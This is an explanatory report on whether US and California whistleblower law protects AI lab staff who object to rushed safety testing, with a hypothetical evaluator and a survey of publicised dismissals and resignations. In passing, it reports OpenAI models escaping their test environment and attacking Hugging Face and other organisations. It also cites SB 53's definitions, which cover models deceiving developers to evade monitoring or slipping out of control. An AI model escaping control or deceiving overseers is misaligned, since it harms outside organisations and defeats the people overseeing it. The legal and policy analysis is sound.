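# Whistleblower protection for AI lab staff who object to unsafe deadlines

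## What does whistleblower law protect, and where does an objection to a deadline fit?

Whistleblower law forbids employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing or danger at work. In the United States, most of it dates from the 1960s or later, and much of it is in statutes on other subjects, such as nuclear power, trucking or securities fraud. Artificial intelligence (AI) labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, employ people to test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Those people sometimes tell their managers that the release date leaves too little time for safety work, or that the hours needed to meet it make the work itself unsafe. Whether a lab may then dismiss or demote them depends first on the ordinary American rule about dismissal, to which whistleblower law is an exception.

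### At-will employment

Under at-will employment, either side may end a job at any time, for any lawful reason or none. The employer may also change the terms of the job without notice. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) gives the examples of cutting pay, benefits or paid leave and changing schedules to suit the employer's needs. Every state presumes that a job is at-will except Montana, which since 1987 has required good cause for dismissal after a probationary period. A contract can override the presumption, but American companies usually negotiate individual agreements only with senior staff.

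Defenders of the doctrine argue that the employer's freedom to dismiss mirrors the employee's freedom to quit and leaves both sides flexible, as Ali (2026) reports in *Filling in the Gap*. Ali replies that this symmetry does not make the arrangement fair, because many workers live from one paycheck to the next. That reply is weaker for a well-paid researcher with other offers, for whom the case for an exception has to rest on the risk to the public, which remains whether or not the person who spotted it can afford to leave.

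Courts have made some exceptions of their own. The most important forbids dismissals that violate public policy. Lawyers usually trace it to *Petermann*, a 1959 California case in which a union ordered an employee to lie to a committee of the state legislature and fired him when he refused. Lying to the committee was a crime, so the court held that firing him for refusing violated the state's public policy. Most states accept only policies found in a statute or constitution, and some courts read even those narrowly. Ali gives the example of *Jarrell v. Frontier West Virginia* (2023), in which a cable technician reported that co-workers were sabotaging communication lines to earn overtime on the repairs. He alleged that someone had died in a medical emergency while the lines were down. He lost because the court reasoned that the criminal statute against the sabotage protected property and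 so did not establish a substantial public policy. In many states, promises in a staff handbook can also bind an employer, though employers now print disclaimers beside them.

That leaves statutes, which NCSL describes as a patchwork for private-sector workers. The employee has to find one that covers their situation, and if none does, the at-will rule applies.

### The elements of a retaliation claim

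The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under 25 statutes. OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements common to all of them: protected activity, employer knowledge, adverse action and a connection between the activity and the action. These elements matter only if the statute covers the person in the first place.

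Many state whistleblower statutes cover only public employees, so they don't protect staff at private labs. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024), does apply to private employers. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it excludes contractors, and AI labs often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). An employee and a contractor running the same test may therefore have different rights.

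The person must also have done something on the statute's list of protected activities. OSHA's investigations manual lists the usual ones: reporting a hazard or violation to a supervisor, giving information to a government agency, testifying, filing a complaint and, under some statutes, refusing to work in specified conditions. Most of the difficulty with deadline objections is in meeting this requirement.

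Someone who made or influenced the employer's decision must also have known of the protected activity or suspected it. Investigators may infer this from circumstances. In one of OSHA's examples, a complaint concerns the only lathe in a plant with one lathe operator. If a senior manager who knew nothing acts on the advice of a hostile supervisor who knew, OSHA attributes the supervisor's knowledge and motive to the manager. An employee who objects directly to her own manager has little difficulty proving knowledge.

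OSHA defines an adverse action as anything that might dissuade a reasonable employee from engaging in the protected activity. Dismissal and demotion qualify, and a reprimand, a change of duties or a transfer to less interesting work may also qualify. This breadth matters at a lab, where a manager can take a researcher off a project without cutting her salary. California courts are somewhat stricter. They require that the action affect the terms, conditions or privileges of employment, so slights that would merely upset someone do not count.

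Finally, there must be a causal link between the complaint and the punishment. Direct proof, such as a termination letter that names the complaint, would settle the question. Otherwise, investigators look at how soon the punishment followed, whether managers had made hostile remarks about the complaint, whether they treated other staff more leniently for the same conduct, and whether the employer's explanation kept changing. Statutes differ on how strong the link must be. In California, the protected activity need only have been a contributing factor.

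### Four choices in every statute

Legislators who write a whistleblower law have to decide who may report, what they may report, to whom, and how sure they must be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, sets out much the same questions for AI. It notes that covering contractors and other third parties makes developers more accountable, but that developers may then have to build extra reporting channels and legal frameworks.

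The law's definition of what a person may report decides most safety cases. Catherine Coward, whose case Ali recounts, had worked for eight years as a nurse on a psychiatric ward in Georgia when a patient there attempted suicide. Management asked the staff on duty for statements. She told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made the attempt possible, and the hospital fired her. In 2017 a Georgia appeals court rejected her whistleblower claim because no state law made understaffing illegal and the court considered staffing a matter of internal policy. Two employees of an Ohio dental company reported a dentist who came to work hungover and had injured a patient. They also lost their statutory claim because the court saw no crime in what they described, though their separate public-policy claim survived.

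These outcomes are typical. Ali finds that the vast majority of state whistleblower statutes protect a report only if the conduct was illegal, or the employee at least reasonably believed it was. A few states also protect reports of danger. New York covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Maine has a lower standard and covers good-faith reports of a practice that would put anyone's health or safety at risk. Coward would have had a much better claim in either state.

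Whether a report is protected can depend as much on who receives it as on what it says. Some state statutes require the employee to tell a supervisor first so that the company can fix the problem; others require a report to the government. An employee who reports to the wrong recipient can lose protection for a report that would otherwise have qualified. California law is broader and covers reports to a government agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. It does not list journalists or colleagues without such authority.

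Whistleblower laws usually require that a person with the employee's knowledge could reasonably have thought the report true. The report can still be protected if it later proves wrong. A "good faith" standard is easier to meet because it requires only honesty. LawAI found both standards in SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. Good faith is enough to use the anonymous internal channel that the law requires of large developers, but a retaliation claim requires reasonable cause. An employee with an honest worry but weak grounds could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under that provision if her employer identified and punished her.

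### Disclosure, objection and refusal

People who are worried about a launch tend to make a disclosure, an objection and a refusal in the same conversation, and the law may treat each one differently. A disclosure passes on information, such as the fact that the team has run only half of the planned tests. An objection is a judgement that a plan is wrong, such as the view that the company should not launch on this date. A refusal is declining to take part.

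One subdivision of Section 1102.5 protects disclosing information and another protects refusing to participate in an unlawful activity, but neither uses a separate word for objecting. In California, an employee who protests against a plan therefore has protection only so far as her protest conveys information that she reasonably believes discloses a breach of law. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2024), the model jury instruction for these cases, includes an optional passage under which disclosing a policy the employee thinks merely unwise or wasteful is not enough for protection.

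Within that limit, California courts have been fairly generous. The employee does not have to name the law she has in mind, and her motive is irrelevant. She can be protected even if the employer already knew the facts or reporting them was part of her job. The last point matters to safety staff at an AI lab, whose job is largely to tell managers about problems and who would otherwise be unprotected when they did so.

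Refusing to take part is riskier than reporting. California's subdivision on refusal protects an employee only if the activity really would break a law or regulation, which the judge decides. An employee who makes a reasonable mistake about the law is therefore protected if she reports the supposed breach but not if she refuses to take part in it. OSHA describes a similar rule in federal trucking law for drivers who refuse a trip because it would break a safety regulation. Under most of the other statutes that OSHA enforces, a reasonable belief is generally enough, but a refusal must usually meet several further conditions. Even if it doesn't, OSHA tells its investigators to check whether the employee did anything else that is protected, so a worker who explained her reasons before refusing may still have a claim based on that explanation.

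The typical whistleblower statute is written for someone who finds something out and passes it on, but legislatures and courts can protect other acts. NCSL lists opposing unlawful discrimination among the acts for which an employer may not retaliate, which comes close to protecting objection itself. The public-policy exception in Texas courts is much narrower, covering only an employee who refused to commit an unlawful act.

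### Why a deadline objection fits badly

An employee who says that a launch date is too early often has no information that the manager lacks. The remark usually goes to the person who set the date, in a meeting or a message, and sounds like ordinary work talk. Courts are wary of treating such talk as whistleblowing. In a passage that the Judicial Council quotes, a California court warned against protecting complaints about personnel matters that arise from the "routine workings and communications of the job site". That case concerned transfers and write-ups, not public safety, but an employer's lawyer would try to argue that a dispute over a deadline belongs in the same category.

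The harm is also only a probability. Coward could point to a suicide attempt that had already happened, and she still lost. An evaluator whose test the company has cut short can report only that part of it is missing, not what that part would have shown. LawAI argues similarly about SB 53 that employees will struggle to work out how much harm a given AI risk could cause, because these risks are novel and probabilistic, and that a law that protects them only above a high threshold may frighten them into silence.

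Often, too, the launch breaks no law. Bommasani and colleagues observe that releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy may clearly pose a risk without violating any existing law. This is the same problem as Coward's, but with a safety policy instead of a staffing policy. SB 53 narrows the gap for the largest developers by making failure to comply with their published safety frameworks a breach of state law, though not every rushed test is such a failure.

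American law leaves scheduling to the employer. Ali argues that courts in public-policy cases have to balance the interests of the employee, the employer and the public without clear standards, and that they often give too much weight to managerial discretion. Courts do have reason to be cautious. If every complaint about a timetable counted as whistleblowing, judges would end up reviewing project plans, and an employee expecting dismissal for poor work could protect herself by complaining first. Ali would protect any reasonable internal report of a public health or safety concern, even if the conduct reported is legal, but would still make the employee prove that the report caused the dismissal and let the employer show an overriding justification. This proposal deals adequately with employees who complain only to protect their jobs. It would help less if an employee refused to work to the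 deadline, because the employer could offer the launch itself as its justification.

### An evaluator and a Friday launch

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI lab in California is responsible for a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a new model could help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon. The plan gives the test ten eight-hour days, or 80 hours. The lab then tells her to finish it in five fourteen-hour days, or 70 hours, so that the model can launch on Friday. The change cuts the test's planned time by an eighth and adds six hours to her working day.

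She does four things:

- (a) She tells her manager that the launch is unsafe.
- (b) She says that the lab's safety framework, the published document on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them, promises the full test.
- (c) Together with two colleagues, she protests against the hours.
- (d) She refuses to sign off.

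## What has happened to AI lab staff who objected to launches?

No public case matches the evaluator's exactly. The closest, which became public in September 2026, involved two OpenAI employees who had emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, the company then added no security measures. In July 2026, months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other organisations.

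New York Times reporters saw the messages, and their account appears in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said in general terms that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Neither employee is known to have suffered for the warning. But both spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the matter, and they could not easily have described a reprisal without revealing their identities.

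### Complaints about testing time

Complaints about rushed testing at OpenAI go back at least to May 2024, when the company launched its GPT-4o model. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI attributed the shorter timelines to more efficient and partly automated testing. Most of the sources for both stories stayed anonymous.

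In June 2024, a month before the Post's report, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four things:

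- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to set up an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

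David Robinson has since made the most direct signed complaint about launch pace. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He then resigned and published an essay in the Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that the company fails to take the care he thinks necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next". According to Reuters' summary in The Standard, he objects to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, and he wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. The summary mentions no reprisal against him. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

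Some evidence supports that reply. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. This is the clearest public example of staff concerns stopping a launch. But by then OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked several outside organisations, and California's attorney general had opened an investigation, so the decision is weak evidence of how managers would treat the same concerns under normal circumstances.

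### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT setting for sexual content. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to the launch and raised child-safety concerns weeks earlier. OpenAI said it dismissed her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee" and that the decision was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone.

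Neither side disputes that she raised concerns or that OpenAI dismissed her. Whether the dismissal was retaliation depends on what happened between her and the male employee, and there is no public evidence about that. The short interval counts in her favour. In OpenAI's favour, an employer must by law take a discrimination complaint seriously, whoever the accused is and whatever that person has recently said about a product. Outsiders cannot rule out retaliation, but Sayidali and colleagues, who are arguing for a stronger federal law, write that almost no one could prove it in this case.

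### Three safety researchers and their phones

The best-documented case is the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October 2026 and later published a fuller account, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had argued for changes at OpenAI, mostly inside the company. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In the summer of 2026 they worried that models with new designs would write out less of that reasoning. Balesni and others drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build such models, and Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then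 chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had let in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Wang's main concern was the speed of AI development as a whole.

They also spoke in public. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak called himself "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

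On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model, Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

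OpenAI accepts that the researchers had voiced safety concerns and says it valued them for doing so. The researchers accept that they talked to outsiders, including over Signal. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers mishandled confidential information and whether that was OpenAI's real reason.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). In a statement on 9 October, reprinted by Financial Express, the company's research leaders referred to "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, but did not specify it. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was wider than their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the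 company's commitment to safety*). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and they say OpenAI has never told them in writing what they mishandled. Each reports a different spoken explanation. Balesni says he was told that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, though he regarded communicating with METR as his job.

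Wang has given the most detailed account. She says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

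The three different explanations could be a sign of pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one, but they could equally reflect three different breaches. OpenAI also had a real secret to protect. Even Anthropic, the rival lab that has promised METR staff access much like an employee's, tells its own staff not to share model designs with them. The dispute is harder to settle because the messages were set to delete themselves, so the best evidence for either side may be gone. Korbak calls self-deleting messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

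On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* confirms the date). They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. They did not ask for their jobs back. OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with their recommendations and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

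Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers also warned of a "chilling" effect on their former colleagues. Korbak later said some of them had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, and he is a party to the dispute. But the fear doesn't depend on who is right, because employees who can't tell which conduct got the three fired will probably avoid all of it, including what OpenAI says it encourages.

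Many outsiders sided with the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history. thezvi recalls Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who says the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. His allegation is unproven, and thezvi allows that OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot easily publish.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

None of the three researchers is publicly known to have sued OpenAI or complained to a government agency, though an agency complaint could stay out of the news. Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 29 October 2026 about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They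 also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The lawmakers also brought up the two employees whose warnings about monitoring had been dismissed by the executives. Casar had already written to OpenAI once, and the lawmakers complained that the company's reply of 31 August had left out those warnings.

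On 9 June 2026 the engineer Devin Kim sued xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and its parent SpaceX in a California state court, alleging retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and says he tried to put safeguards on Grok's development. He alleges that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards even though Elon Musk, the company's founder, expected proper safety testing. He also alleges that Ba abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

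*Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, a Reuters report carried by The Spokesman-Review, gives only Kim's side of the suit because neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. His lawyers wrote in the complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They had good reason to tie his safety concerns to lawbreaking, since California's whistleblower statute protects reports of lawbreaking and Kim's underlying worry was about danger.

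California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair-competition law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also accuses OpenAI of having "disregarded red flags", according to The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Pusateri responded that the suit singles OpenAI out for a problem that every major lab has found.

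The suit could matter to employees even though it does not concern retaliation and a victory for the state would not restore anyone's job. If the case reaches discovery, the state's lawyers could request internal warnings like the two employees' emails, and a court could then examine what the executives knew when they set the schedule. According to the complaint, OpenAI has so far answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

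### A resignation at Anthropic and a letter with over a thousand names

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack. He called the findings a moment of alarm. In a resignation message that spread widely online, he warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Published accounts of his departure do not mention a dispute over a particular launch or any retaliation.

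Coxon's warning drew attention to an idea that lab employees had already put forward together. Washenko (2026) reported on 28 July, in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, that a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It called on the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could keep up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing" according to the three researchers' letter, later put the number of signatories at 1,386, including herself. She guessed they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading labs. After Coxon resigned, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed the idea of pacing.

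Wang is the only signatory named in the coverage as having lost a job afterwards, and neither she nor OpenAI has publicly attributed this to her signature. No other signatory is publicly known to have reported a reprisal. These outcomes don't show that objecting to a launch is safe, because the signatories were addressing the government and didn't hold up a product. More than a thousand colleagues also signed, and two of their chief executives came to support the idea. An evaluator who tells her manager that a launch two days away must wait has none of these advantages.

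### Which cases concern a deadline?

| Who | Objection | What followed | Was time the issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI employees | Weak monitoring during tests | Executives cited the release date; no known reprisal | Yes |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | Too little care as launches follow one another | He resigned | Yes, but across many launches |
| OpenAI executive | "Adult mode" and risks to children | Dismissal; OpenAI cites sex discrimination | No |
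| Balesni and Korbak, OpenAI | Models that are harder to monitor; limited access for METR | Dismissal; OpenAI cites handling of information | No |
| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | Speed of AI development | Dismissal; OpenAI cites handling of information | Yes, but for the whole industry |
| Devin Kim, xAI | Missing safeguards on Grok | Dismissal; he is suing | Not in the reported allegations |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Danger from advanced AI | He resigned | No |

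Only the two employees' case involves both a specific complaint about testing and a release date, and it was the executives who brought up the date. The employees had asked for better monitoring, which might have delayed the release. The executive who opposed adult mode objected to the product itself, so a later launch might not have satisfied her. None of the dismissals followed a known objection to a launch date, and nobody in the table is known to have refused to sign off on a test.

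### Why the public cases are a biased sample

Nobody outside the labs knows how many employees object to a launch in a given year, so these cases cannot show how often an objection ends in dismissal. They probably make dismissal look more common than it is, because nobody writes a news story when a manager agrees to another week of testing. Outsiders know about the concerns over GPT-6.1 Astra only because OpenAI cancelled a planned release.

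Other pressures keep bad outcomes hidden. Some former employees have signed agreements that restrict what they can say, and others may have settled quietly. Speaking out is also easier for people with good prospects. Kim was president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, when he sued. A junior evaluator whose visa or mortgage depends on her job is less likely to speak publicly, even if her employer treated her badly.

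OpenAI accounts for most of the cases, which may reflect press attention as much as the company itself. It has had more known incidents of misbehaving models than its rivals, and reporters have followed it closely. Kokotajlo, now one of its critics, told the Times that OpenAI's security was very bad but that other AI companies were not much better. Without similar reporting on those companies, their lack of public cases is weak evidence that their staff can object safely.

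The sample is also unreliable evidence of employers' motives. An employee dismissed for real misconduct can sincerely believe, or claim, that her safety work was the cause. Employers usually keep personnel matters private, as OpenAI says it does, so the public tends to hear more detail from the employee than from the company. This makes the company look worse whether or not it retaliated.

Everyone in the table kept their job without known consequences, resigned or was dismissed. Nobody reports a milder punishment, such as a bad review, a transfer to duller work or exclusion from the next launch, although OSHA would count some of these as adverse actions. Such punishments are easier for a manager to impose than a dismissal and much less likely to make the news.

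## Which US laws protect an employee who says a launch is unsafe?

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI staff. One bill was pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An employee who objects to a launch must therefore rely mainly on state law, and California's matters most because so many AI companies are based there.

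### California's general whistleblower statute

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees who report lawbreaking (subdivision (b)) or refuse to take part in it (subdivision (c)). Neither subdivision covers conduct that is dangerous but legal, which LawAI considers a significant gap for AI. Before 2026, an evaluator in California who thought a launch was reckless would have struggled to name a law it broke.

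SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107*, 2025). It protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if the lab has broken no law. It also gives developers new legal duties, and any employee may report a breach of them under section 1102.5. In a dispute over a deadline, these duties are usually more useful than the protection for reports of danger.

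### Reporting a catastrophic danger under SB 53

Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They protect only a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include a death caused by a model that has escaped control, harm from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

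An employee who tests whether a model could help build a biological weapon is almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53. LawAI thinks the law's wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to the safety team, or even to those on the team who work on catastrophic risks. SB 53 does not protect contractors or the outside firms that evaluate models.

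The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk". The text of the law, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

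- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Several exclusions narrow this further. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information already publicly available in much the same form, so a lab could tell an evaluator worried about biological weapons that the model only repeats what is in textbooks. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count either. LawAI adds that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the list, however large, and that a risk of 49 deaths is apparently too small to report.

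The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring show how hard this test would be to apply. The attack on Hugging Face months later was the kind of event on the list. But to rely on this part of SB 53, the employees would have needed reasonable cause to believe that poor monitoring created a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and few people who email an executive about monitoring have estimated the possible casualties or damage.

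Protection also depends on who receives the report. Section 1107.1 covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers must report critical safety incidents to that office. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

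A protected report might not delay the launch. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks. Starting in 2027, the law requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees, which should give outsiders their first idea of how often staff use the law.

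### What a lab risks by retaliating

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, while a large developer that breaks SB 53's other rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The act's minimum annual revenue for a "large" developer is $500 million, or about $10,000 every ten and a half minutes, so LawAI is surely right that the fine alone will not deter anyone.

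A lawsuit is a bigger threat, though the act leaves some doubt about what an employee could win. It lets a successful plaintiff recover attorney's fees, but Luskin points out that it does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. LawAI still expects that an employee could recover damages.

An employee can also ask for a court order while her case is pending. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the whistleblower rules, and must consider whether the lab's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. Such an order could presumably put an evaluator back in her job within weeks instead of years, though the model would probably be on sale by then.

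A dismissed employee may have another claim under the public-policy exception to at-will employment. Luskin argues that this exception gives AI employees in California significant rights without requiring them to meet SB 53's demanding thresholds. That may well be true, but the exception helps only people who have lost their jobs, so an evaluator moved to duller work would still need a statute for protection.

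### How skipping a test can break the law

SB 53's duties on safety frameworks avoid most of these difficulties. They work as follows:

1. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. "Large" means that the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.
2. The framework must describe how the company assesses whether a model has catastrophic capabilities and how it reviews those assessments before deciding to release the model.
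3. If the company does not do what its framework promises, it breaks state law. The Attorney General can sue for a penalty.
4. Because the failure breaks state law, section 1102.5(b) protects any employee who reports it with reasonable cause.

Suppose a lab promises in its framework that outside experts will try to misuse every new model before release, then skips that exercise to launch on Friday. A marketing employee who learns of this may report it to her manager or the Attorney General. She does not have to estimate how many people the model could kill. She also does not have to be a covered employee, because SB 53 expressly preserves section 1102.5 for staff outside that group.

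A rushed launch can break the act in other ways. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has complied with its framework. A lab that cuts a test short and then publishes a report implying that it finished the test may have committed a separate breach, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. According to LawAI, employees had no such protection for correcting their company's safety claims before SB 53. The act covers them only if they take the correction to the authorities or the right people inside the company, not to the public.

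The weakness in this protection is that the company writes the promise. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but the length of testing is not one of them. If the framework says only that the lab will assess biological risk before release, and managers allow one night for it, the lab can argue that it kept its word. An employee who thinks one night is far too short has no broken promise to cite. The act may even encourage vague promises, because a company that commits to ten days of testing takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids.

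A lab can also change its framework, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version and explain any material change. In principle, managers could remove a testing commitment on Wednesday, launch on Friday and tell the public weeks later. A court might refuse to treat an unpublished amendment as the framework the lab had to follow, but the act's wording is unclear on this.

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports that the developer "has violated" the act, so if she complains two days before the launch, the lab could also reply that it hasn't violated anything yet. Her best answer would be that the breach occurred when managers cut the test, because the act requires the lab to implement its framework, not just publish it. That argument seems sound, but she would be safer if the statute covered planned breaches too.

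### Which companies does SB 53 cover?

In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and it classified only OpenAI as large. That list is now out of date, and the San Francisco Public Press had already described Anthropic as a large firm subject to the law.

Anthropic, Google and Meta all earn far more than $500 million a year. xAI probably meets the revenue test too, because the act counts affiliates' revenue and SpaceX is now xAI's parent. How much computing power each company has used is uncertain, because companies rarely publish that number. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. All four have very likely passed 10^26 operations, since their newest models compete with OpenAI's.

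California does not publish a list of covered companies. From 2027, New York's frontier AI law will require large developers to file disclosure statements, and the regulator must publish the names of those that do, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The two states define a large frontier developer in the same way, so New York's list should also identify most of the companies that California covers.

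### How legislators narrowed SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer who reported a danger. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, the bill's drafters replaced dozens of lines and limited that protection to employees whose work covers critical safety incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, later told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved.

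Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the outcome. He said AI companies were worried about bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets. He argued that if too many people qualified, the number who might use the protection unfairly "goes really high".

His concern about unfair use is reasonable, but his concern about secrets is less convincing. Section 1107.1 protects only reports made to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and the act exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. The Attorney General may share these reports with the legislature or other agencies, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. Excluding contractors therefore does little to keep secrets from the press.

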